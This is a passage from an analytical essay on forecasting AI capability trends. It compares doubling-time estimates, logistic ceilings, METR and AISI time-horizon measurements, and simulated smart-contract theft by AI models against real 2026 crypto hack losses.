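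Starting too early causes a different problem. Kochańczyk, Grabowski and Lipniacki (2020), in *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19*, estimated doubling times for eight places in two ways. The estimates ranged from 1.86 to 2.88 days when they used the two weeks after the hundredth confirmed case, and from 1.92 to 12.6 days when they used the 30 days after the first case. For Germany, the two methods gave 2.56 and 12.56 days. A few early cases are a poor guide to how an epidemic will spread, because growth depends heavily on whether one of the first patients happens to infect many others. The simulated-theft trend has a similar weakness in its first small success, although chance there could have made the growth look either faster or slower.

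Waiting for a hundred cases reduces the influence of chance but shortens the record. A window that runs too long includes the later slowdown. Ma simulated an outbreak with a known initial growth rate and fitted lines to periods ending anywhere from the third week to the thirteenth. Short windows gave erratic estimates, and with longer windows the estimates fell steadily as fewer people were left to infect. Ma concludes that no reliable method exists for choosing the window. A forecaster can at least publish the doubling time for several start dates, as METR does.

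### Which models count

Many AI trends include only models that set a record when they came out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, uses such models for its forecasts. It forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks three years ahead, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and warns that the trend may already have changed.

Leaving out weaker models makes sense for a question about the most capable attacker, but it also makes the data look tidier than they are. In the invented series, the model at month 4 only equals the previous best. Removing it leaves the slope at exactly 0.75 but raises R² from 0.93 to 0.96 and lowers the standard error from 0.12 to 0.11.

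Selecting only record scores can also change the slope. A record score is often partly luck, and the more models someone tests, the luckier the best one is likely to be. Suppose each model's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one doubling. The best of two equally capable models would then score 0.6 doublings above their true level on average, and the best of ten would score 1.5 above it. If testers went from two models per quarter to ten, the record would rise by almost one doubling with no improvement in the models.

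Testers also choose which models to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help it assess risks from autonomous AI. In mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. It also said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the newest models are the hardest to place on the trend.

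### Unequal tests

Fitting a line compares models fairly only if each had a similar chance to perform well. Every model in the smart-contract test had a one-hour limit, but a model that runs on faster hardware can take more steps in that time. If more generous test conditions had doubled the takings of the last two invented models, the slope would have risen from 0.75 to 0.90 and the doubling time would have fallen to 1.1 months.

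METR tries to get the best performance from each model by choosing a suitable scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) and checking that the model did not run short of tokens. This avoids underrating a model that works badly with a standard set-up, but part of the measured difference between two models may come from their scaffolds.

When METR replaced its testing platform, it measured five models on both the old and the new one, using the same tasks. From GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon rose from 9.2 to 122 minutes on the old platform (3.7 doublings) and from 6 to 164 minutes on the new one (4.8 doublings), so the measured growth rate was 28 per cent higher on the new platform. The individual horizons have wide uncertainty intervals, and three models tested on the enlarged set of tasks got very similar results on both platforms. The platform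 probably has little effect on METR's long-run trend, but a difference of one doubling would matter a lot in a series of five models.

### Running totals

Fitting a line to a running total makes a growth rate seem more precise than it is. If thieves steal an unusually large amount in March, the total for every later month includes the extra money. Neighbouring points therefore share most of their errors and lie close to a smooth curve, so the standard formulas give too narrow an interval for the rate.

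King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect of fitting models to running totals, using simulated outbreaks with a known transmission rate. They generated 500 39-week outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise, and fitted the same epidemic model to the weekly cases and to the running totals. The estimates were fairly accurate on average either way, but the 99 per cent intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. King and colleagues advise modellers never to fit running totals.

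The same pattern appears in estimates from the 2014 Ebola epidemic. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) compared 16 estimates of how many people each patient infected early in the epidemic. The typical interval was about 85 per cent narrower in the 11 estimates from running totals than in the five from counts for separate periods. With so few estimates, the exact percentage means little, but the direction of the difference agrees with the simulations.

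The points in the simulated-theft series share errors much as those in a running total do, although the series is not a running total. Once models can steal from the FPC contract, later and stronger models will usually steal from it too, so a single contract holding a lot of money raises the scores of several successive models.

### Errors that build up

In the five-model regression, each gap from the line affects only one model. If a model scores 0.8 doublings below the line, the next one is still expected to fall on it. But when a developer discovers a better training method, its later models keep the benefit, and the whole path shifts upwards.

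Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model for such lasting surprises, called a random walk with drift. They apply it to the costs of technologies, which tend to fall exponentially. With y for the logarithm of the cost in a given year,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where μ, the drift, is the average change per year and n(t) is that year's random shock. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks add up. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add the estimated drift for every year ahead.

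The drift estimate is the average of the past yearly changes. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by the number of changes, because the values in between cancel out. For simulated theft, the doubling time would therefore depend entirely on the first total, $5,000, and the latest one. The models in between would only show how noisy the series is.

The forecast can go wrong because the estimated drift is wrong and because new shocks arrive. Farmer and Lafond combine the two in one formula for the expected squared error, measured relative to the noise in the series:

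E[(error / K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past changes used for the estimate, τ is the number of periods ahead being forecast, and K̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the shock in one period. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate the size of the shocks.

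With five past changes and a forecast five periods ahead, the result is (4/2) · (5 + 25/5) = 20. With 20 past changes, it is (19/17) · (5 + 25/20), or about 7. The square roots of these results give typical errors of 4.5 and 2.6 times the noise of a single period.

The two terms in the brackets are equal when τ equals m. When τ is larger than m, error in the estimated rate contributes more than all the future shocks. With one year of data and a forecast three years ahead, the estimated rate contributes three times as much squared error as future shocks do.

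Four models provide only three changes, so m is 3. The formula then has no finite value because its denominator is zero, and it doesn't apply to smaller values of m either. A forecaster can still calculate a 90 per cent interval, but errors far outside it are so large and frequent that the average squared error is infinite. The few models behind the 0.7-month doubling time are at or near the minimum for this formula.

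The five invented models provide four changes, of 2.5, 0, 3 and 0.5 doublings. These average 1.5 per two-month step, the same growth rate as in the regression, with a standard deviation of 1.47. Twelve months is six steps, so the formula gives 3 · (6 + 36/4) = 45. The typical error is therefore √45 × 1.47, or 9.9 doublings, on a forecast of nine doublings. The next table compares the 90 per cent intervals from all four methods.

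| Method | Errors it allows for | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over models | Which models happened to be tested | 128 to 2,050-fold |
| Regression, slope only | Error in the slope | 47 to 5,600-fold |
| Regression, new model's score | Slope, level and scatter around the line | 19 to 20,000-fold |
| Random walk with drift | Drift and shocks that last | 0.05 to 5.6 million-fold |

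The last interval is too wide to be useful, and its lower end makes little sense because the best available model can't get worse while older models remain available. In these data a large change tends to follow a small one, which fits the regression better than the random walk. But five scores give only four changes, far too few to rule out the random walk, in which departures from the trend persist.

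Farmer's group later found signs that regression can be misleading even with longer records. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the costs of 51 products and technologies with total units produced to date. In about half the cases, a standard check pointed to a risk of spurious regression, in which two series appear closely related merely because both drift over time. The researchers therefore modelled yearly changes instead of levels. A high R² for AI scores against release dates calls for similar caution, since almost any series that mostly rises will produce one.

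### Forecasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes and reached up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, which makes the typical error about 40 per cent larger. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to correlation between shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for this correlation and chose its value, 0.63, to match the observed errors. That choice partly explains the close fit, although a single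 value worked at nearly all 20 horizons.

Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly noise roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. At that ratio, the basic formula gives a typical error of about two-thirds of the predicted improvement when five years of data are used to forecast five years ahead, before any allowance for correlated shocks. Such an error hardly matters if costs fall by 5 per cent a year. But if costs halve every year, the forecast is a 32-fold reduction, and an error of that size means the actual reduction could be 3-fold or 300-fold.

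Despite this, Farmer and Lafond argue that technological trends are forecastable. Trends in their data do sometimes change suddenly, but not so much or so often that past rates become useless. Their forecast errors also fell as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable. Rates can also differ enormously between technologies. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years. Even rough estimates of these rates would have helped someone choose between the two.

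Their solar forecast shows what they mean by forecastable. From 33 yearly price changes, they predicted that solar panel prices would keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, but they gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They see these probabilities as the main advantage of such a forecast over a single predicted value.

Their evidence is good, but they selected the technologies with hindsight. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in the past would not have had that full record. The results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that did keep improving, and someone looking at a new and promising series can't yet know whether it will be one of them.

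### Yearly costs and model releases

The hindcasts use one observation per year, so every change covers the same length of time, but AI companies release models irregularly. A statistician could adapt the random walk by making the expected size of the shocks depend on the time between releases, but Farmer and Lafond's simple formula does not do this. Filling the gaps with interpolated monthly values would be worse, because it would turn the four changes in the invented series into eight and make the estimate look more reliable without adding any information.

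Successive AI scores may also come from different companies, from large and small models, or from models with different scaffolds, whereas a yearly cost series follows one product. Some of the variation between scores is measurement error that doesn't carry over to the next model, and some is lasting progress. A suitable statistical model would need to include both, but a handful of scores is too few to separate them.

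The size of Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors also cannot be applied to the smart-contract tests. They assume normally distributed shocks and found little sign of heavy tails in their errors, but in the smart-contract tests one contract can move the total by several doublings. The fastest improvement among their 53 technologies was in DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. Simulated theft doubled every 1.3 months, nearly eight times as fast, so their data don't show how reliable a trend at that speed would be.

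The comparison between τ and m is more general, because it depends only on how far ahead the forecast reaches relative to the length of the record. The record from Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview covers 4.4 months. In a twelve-month forecast based on that record, error in the estimated growth rate would contribute about 2.7 times as much to the squared error as all future shocks combined.

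## Can early data show whether growth will continue, speed up or level off?

The intervals in the last section allow for error in the growth rate and for random shocks, but they assume that growth stays exponential. A few early results rarely show whether it will. A curve that is about to level off can be within about 15% of one that will keep growing, yet a year later the two can differ 50-fold.

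### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Growth towards a limit often follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write its growth as

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small, the bracket is almost 1, which leaves dy/dt = k · y, the equation for exponential growth. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

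y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the turning point, when y reaches half of L and its monthly gains start to get smaller. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so y is close to the pure exponential L · e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential leaves 1 − f, where f = y/L is the share of the ceiling reached so far. On a logarithmic scale, the logistic curve therefore lies below the exponential by

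shortfall = −log₂(1 − f) doublings

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall in doublings | Current doubling time, as a multiple of the early one | Time to the turning point, in early doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.11 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 | passed 3.2 ago |

The five invented models in the last section typically missed their fitted line by 0.77 doublings. If the last of them had reached 10 per cent of a ceiling, the slowdown would have put it 0.15 doublings below exponential growth, a fifth of the usual scatter. It would take about 26 models at that level to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.15 doublings. The slowdown is even harder to detect in practice because a slight change in the fitted line's slope can hide it. Yet growth over the following year would be tenfold at most,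 while the fitted line predicts 512-fold growth.

The series' shortfall below exponential growth is smaller than the scatter in the data until the series reaches 41 per cent of its ceiling. With a doubling time of 1.3 months, the turning point is then about three weeks away.

### Growth rates and ceilings

Sandberg and colleagues argue that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. This is because the ceiling enters the equation only through y/L, which is close to zero as long as y is small. After the turning point, new data narrow the estimate of the ceiling but add little about the early growth rate.

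The difficulty is worse if the true curve isn't logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one starts to bend, so no one could tell them apart before then, even with unlimited noise-free data. The researchers also simulated epidemics in a population with a small group and a large one. Two simulations with different immunity and incubation periods produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

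Curve-fitting software will return a turning point and a ceiling for any series, even from early data. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted turning point tends to fall close to the date of the forecast, and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so these are the same error. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated from early data as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance from the start.

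Outside knowledge, such as the true growth rate, can help in estimating where growth will level off, though one experiment that appears to show this is weaker evidence than it looks. The experiment drew five noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27 per cent of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the true growth rate was supplied. However, the estimates started from the assumption that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The middle of that range happens to be the true ceiling, so data with no information at all would have given an average of 1.

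### Has the growth of time horizons sped up?

Time horizons are a good test of these ideas because METR, AISI and the safety research firm Lyptus Research have all measured them repeatedly. Lyptus applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The table compares the three groups' estimates, with the Lyptus figures taken from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

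| Group | Tasks | Earlier or longer-run estimate | More recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software | 6.4 months (since 2019) | 2.9 months (since 2024) |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive cyber | 9.8 months (since 2019) | 5.7 months (since 2024) |
| AISI | Cyber | 8 months (made in November 2025) | 4.7 months (since late 2024) |

The three studies agree on the direction, but they aren't independent, because they tested many of the same models with similar methods. They agree less on the rates. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, which he called a rough research note, had also used METR's method on cyber tasks. He estimated a doubling time of about five months from five years of model releases, roughly half the long-run figure from Lyptus.

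AISI checked how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can show whether a single result strongly affects the estimate, but not whether the rate is about to change. AISI's estimate from three months earlier was far outside the 4.1 to 5.0 month range, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

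AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. On software tasks, at least, Mythos Preview barely changed the trend. AISI used METR's data to estimate a doubling time for these tasks since late 2024, at 80 per cent reliability, and got 4.2 months without the model and 4.0 with it.

A shorter doubling time for recent models has two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The growth rate may be rising continuously, in which case even the latest estimate of it will be too low for next year. Or it may have risen once, around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's original report had already suggested a doubling every three to five months from 2024 on, but based on only six data points.

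Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures of AI capability. Three sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on. This exception suggests that the speed-up came from a particular change in how companies train models rather than a general tendency for progress to accelerate, but a single exception is weak evidence.

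### When models outgrow the test

On a test with a maximum score, progress appears to level off as models approach the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, but testers can locate a model's horizon only if they have tasks long enough that the model fails them. If a test has become too easy to produce those failures, the results set no upper limit on the estimate.

AISI's cyber suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

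The token limit keeps results comparable over time, but it also affects the measured growth rate. AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit probably makes growth look slower than it would for an attacker with a large budget. In the Lyptus study, the best models managed tasks of about three hours on two million tokens. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens on the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the Lyptus rate. The true gain may be smaller, because retrying only the failed tasks can raise a score but can't lower it.

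METR ran into the same problem with software tasks. After correcting a statistical mistake in early March 2026, it put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, a model released two months earlier. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.7 doublings. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

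To get a horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is another logistic curve, but it is a function of task length, not calendar time. In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its results depend on this curve and other choices.

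| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Up to about twofold either way | ±1 |
| Another plausible success curve | Down by up to 35% | −0.6 |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | Down by 40% | −0.7 |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | Down by about 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |

The study found that if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Because no task was longer than 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to correct this.

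The task lengths are also uncertain. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. About 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data are more likely to be overestimates.

Most of these corrections matter far more for the newest models than for older ones, so the trend is least reliable at the end, where any acceleration or slowdown would first appear.

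### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but this method lets their difficulty vary. The reanalysis then models the growth of ability over time with four curves: a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon), two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off.

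All four fitted the existing results about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year threshold appears in forecasts of fully automated programming.

| Growth in the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
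| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval is valid only if growth is exponential, and the data don't show whether it is.

METR staff replied that results going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. The reanalysis added those results, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. None of them fitted a visible kink in 2024, which again looks more like a change of rate than a smooth acceleration. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

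The level is in dispute too, at least for higher reliability. The reanalysis puts the 80 per cent horizon about ten times lower than METR does, because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got values about twice as high as METR's. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20, or more than four doublings. The author says this only shifts the level and moves forecasts by about a year at most. But in the exponential version, using a random task instead of a typical one delays the one-month threshold by 20 months.

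### Did the curve turn in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that growth might already be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve to an earlier version of the data and put the turning point far in the future. It now cites this instability as a reason not to use logistic curves, since small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

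The logistic curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. However, Ge and colleagues calculated the errors from the horizons themselves, so the few latest models, with horizons of two or three hours, outweigh all the earlier ones. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of one doubling counts the same at 30 seconds as at three hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

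Later measurements are strong evidence against the logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. Their turning point was in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. METR added that result in December 2025, two months before Ge and colleagues published. The result's uncertainty interval included three hours, but Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the enlarged test, and more than seven when only private tasks are counted.

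The fitted turning point was less than six months before the end of the data, where Sandberg and colleagues would expect a false one to appear.

Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. Here, an AI system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second would do so on 6 June 2026. A new technique can add a third curve before the second flattens, so exponential growth continues as long as breakthroughs keep arriving. In the simplified version they analyse mathematically, growth slows each time one component levels off. METR's doubling times have instead become shorter, which is consistent with the fitted version if reasoning improves faster than basic ability did.

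This is a reasonable account of how a long exponential trend can arise from technologies that each level off. It doesn't predict when the trend will end, because nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they also say continued exponential growth is plausible.

### The trend in late 2026

METR replaced part of its outgrown test in November 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential growth continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models do less well on tasks that need judgement. AI models also designed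 evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. On checkable tasks, then, no slowdown had appeared five months after the second turning point proposed by Ge and colleagues.

There are also signs of a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Its main finding, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress, but said it had little confidence in this view, which had changed several times during the assessment. It also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily check the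 result, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Another apparent break is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

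How much of that is acceleration depends on the slow period before it. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91, about as much as the slower line gives for the whole period up to early 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The factor of seven therefore compares a recovery with a period when progress in pretraining had nearly stopped.

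gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes this objection to METR's analysis. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, gw argues, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the steep line is a one-off catch-up and will flatten once the backlog is gone. OpenAI's own account is fairly close to this. It attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although it adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. The few months of data since February are compatible with either a catch-up or a lasting change of pace.

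Even a lasting change in the loss trend would not translate directly into a change in time horizons. Time horizons grew exponentially from 2023 to 2025 while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, because the gains came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and points out that loss doesn't depend on those stages. Loss also has a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. OpenAI expects that near the floor, loss will fall more slowly but each small reduction will bring a larger improvement in ability, so even a clear slowdown in this series would not mean that capabilities were levelling off.

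OpenAI's *Research acceleration* offers a different check, using records of everyday work to estimate how often AI agents completed research tasks at the company without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula, the length of task that agents complete 46 per cent of the time doubled about every 4.6 months. This is close to the pace on tests, but the tasks agents could complete at work were much shorter. In October they failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had put the horizon of Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, at 12 hours.

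In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that real-world horizons are shorter and grow more slowly than the charts imply. He looks at 80 per cent success, and this choice makes a large difference. Extending the same two curves to 80 per cent gives a doubling time of about 19 months. That figure isn't reliable, because 80 per cent is far beyond success rates of 13 to 46 per cent, but it agrees with his claim. Agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only a little better at reliably finishing shorter ones.

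### A ceiling in the world

Nobody knows a ceiling for time horizons, if there is one. Simulated theft has one that doesn't need to be estimated from the trend, because thieves cannot take more money than the contracts hold. Smart contracts in DeFi hold about $100 billion. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation, and

log₂($100 billion / $35 million) = 11.5 doublings

Counting from the model's release in early April 2026, a trend that doubles every 0.7 months would reach the full amount in the contracts in 8 months, in December 2026. If it doubles every 1.3 months, it would take 15 months, until July 2027. Neither rate can continue beyond its date unless the amount in the contracts grows.

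Growth could easily slow with little warning. If simulated theft followed a logistic curve with a $100 billion ceiling, it would be only 0.15 doublings below the exponential when it reached $10 billion. At the faster rate, it would reach $10 billion after nearly six months and the turning point after eight. The slowdown would then become obvious within about two months, during which AI companies might release one or two new models.

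These dates are upper limits on how long each rate can last. Growth could slow sooner because the remaining contracts are harder to rob, their owners repair them or depositors withdraw their money. The calculation doesn't account for any of these causes, so it can't show when growth will slow.

The ceiling is also uncertain. If only 1 per cent of the money is in contracts with an exploitable flaw, the limit is $1 billion, and the trend would reach it in 3.4 or 6.3 months. A tenfold error in the ceiling moves the date by only 2.3 months at the faster rate and 4.3 months at the slower one, but it changes the estimate of possible damage by a factor of ten.

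The starting value is a weaker part of the calculation. The $35 million came from 12 contracts that thieves had already robbed, so it doesn't measure what the model could take from all the contracts in use. If the model could already take $350 million from them, the remaining time shrinks to 5.7 or 10.6 months.

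## Do real losses follow simulated ones?

Real theft did not follow the faster simulated trend, which doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate, thieves would have emptied every DeFi contract by December 2026. Hackers struck far more often in 2026 than in 2025, but they took most of the money by stealing keys and deceiving employees, which the simulations don't cover.

### More hacks, less money

Hackers carried out 207 crypto thefts in the first half of 2026, compared with 83 a year earlier, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). That is a doubling time of 9.1 months. Over the same period, the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million, a halving time of 9.7 months. A forecast extrapolated from these figures would show crypto theft growing or shrinking depending on whether it used the number of thefts or the amount stolen.

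The two series diverge because they depend on different kinds of attack. Smart contract exploits were 125 of the 207 hacks. Thefts of keys and other attacks on infrastructure and operations made up only about 15 per cent of hacks but 76 per cent of losses. Losses from all other attacks were about $233 million, including $24 million that thieves took by physical force, so smart contract exploits accounted for at most about $209 million.

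The median hack took $219,000, while the mean was $4.7 million. If all 207 hacks had been of median size, the total would have been $45 million. Two thefts in April, of $285 million from the trading platform Drift and $292 million from the DeFi service KelpDAO, made up 59 per cent of the half-year's losses. TRM Labs attributes both to North Korea. Neither was a smart contract exploit (Protos, *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year*, 2026).

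### Without the largest thefts

The 2025 total depends heavily on one theft of about $1.45 billion, from the crypto exchange Bybit in February. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) excludes this theft and concludes that losses rose by 28 per cent, from $1.03 billion in the first half of 2025 to $1.32 billion in the first half of 2026. But it keeps the largest theft in the 2026 figure, from KelpDAO. Without that theft, the 2026 figure is also just over $1 billion, so the increase disappears. With both thefts excluded, TRM Labs' totals show that losses fell between the two periods, from about $850 million to $680 million.

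That changed on 29 October, when thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, more than all the hacks of 2025 put together. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) compares the first ten months of each year and finds that, without Binance, losses in 2026 were about 5 per cent lower than in 2025. Because this comparison leaves out Binance but keeps Bybit in the 2025 figure, it is lopsided in the opposite direction from CertiK's. The last two rows of the table use Frances's list of large thefts and treat both years alike.

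| Thefts left out, January to October | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.51 billion | $8.74 billion | 3.5 times as much |
| Binance only | $2.51 billion | $2.38 billion | 5 per cent less |
| The largest in each year | $1.11 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.1 times as much |
| The four largest in each year | $0.70 billion | $1.38 billion | 2.0 times as much |

Measured on equal terms, losses doubled in about 11 or 12 months. The number of incidents rose from 120 to 325, doubling every 8.3 months. Both rates are fast by the standards of ordinary crime, but a 1.3-month doubling time would have meant 600-fold growth over the same period.

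The first row shows that a doubling time means little when one event dominates the data. A 3.5-fold rise in a year is a doubling every 6.7 months, but one night produced the entire rise. At the end of September the 2026 total was still below the 2025 one, $2.24 billion against $2.48 billion, so the same calculation would have given no growth.

Much of the like-for-like growth came in the third quarter. Investimenti Magazine's *Cripto* (2026) reports CertiK's figures for that quarter: losses of $1.26 billion, up 53.9 per cent from the second quarter, in 247 incidents. Four thefts accounted for three-quarters of the losses. The two largest, both in September, took $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget and $319 million from Liquid Network, a side network for bitcoin. iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió dos grandes hackeos* puts the total for September at $772.4 million, which leaves only about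 $66 million for all other thefts that month.

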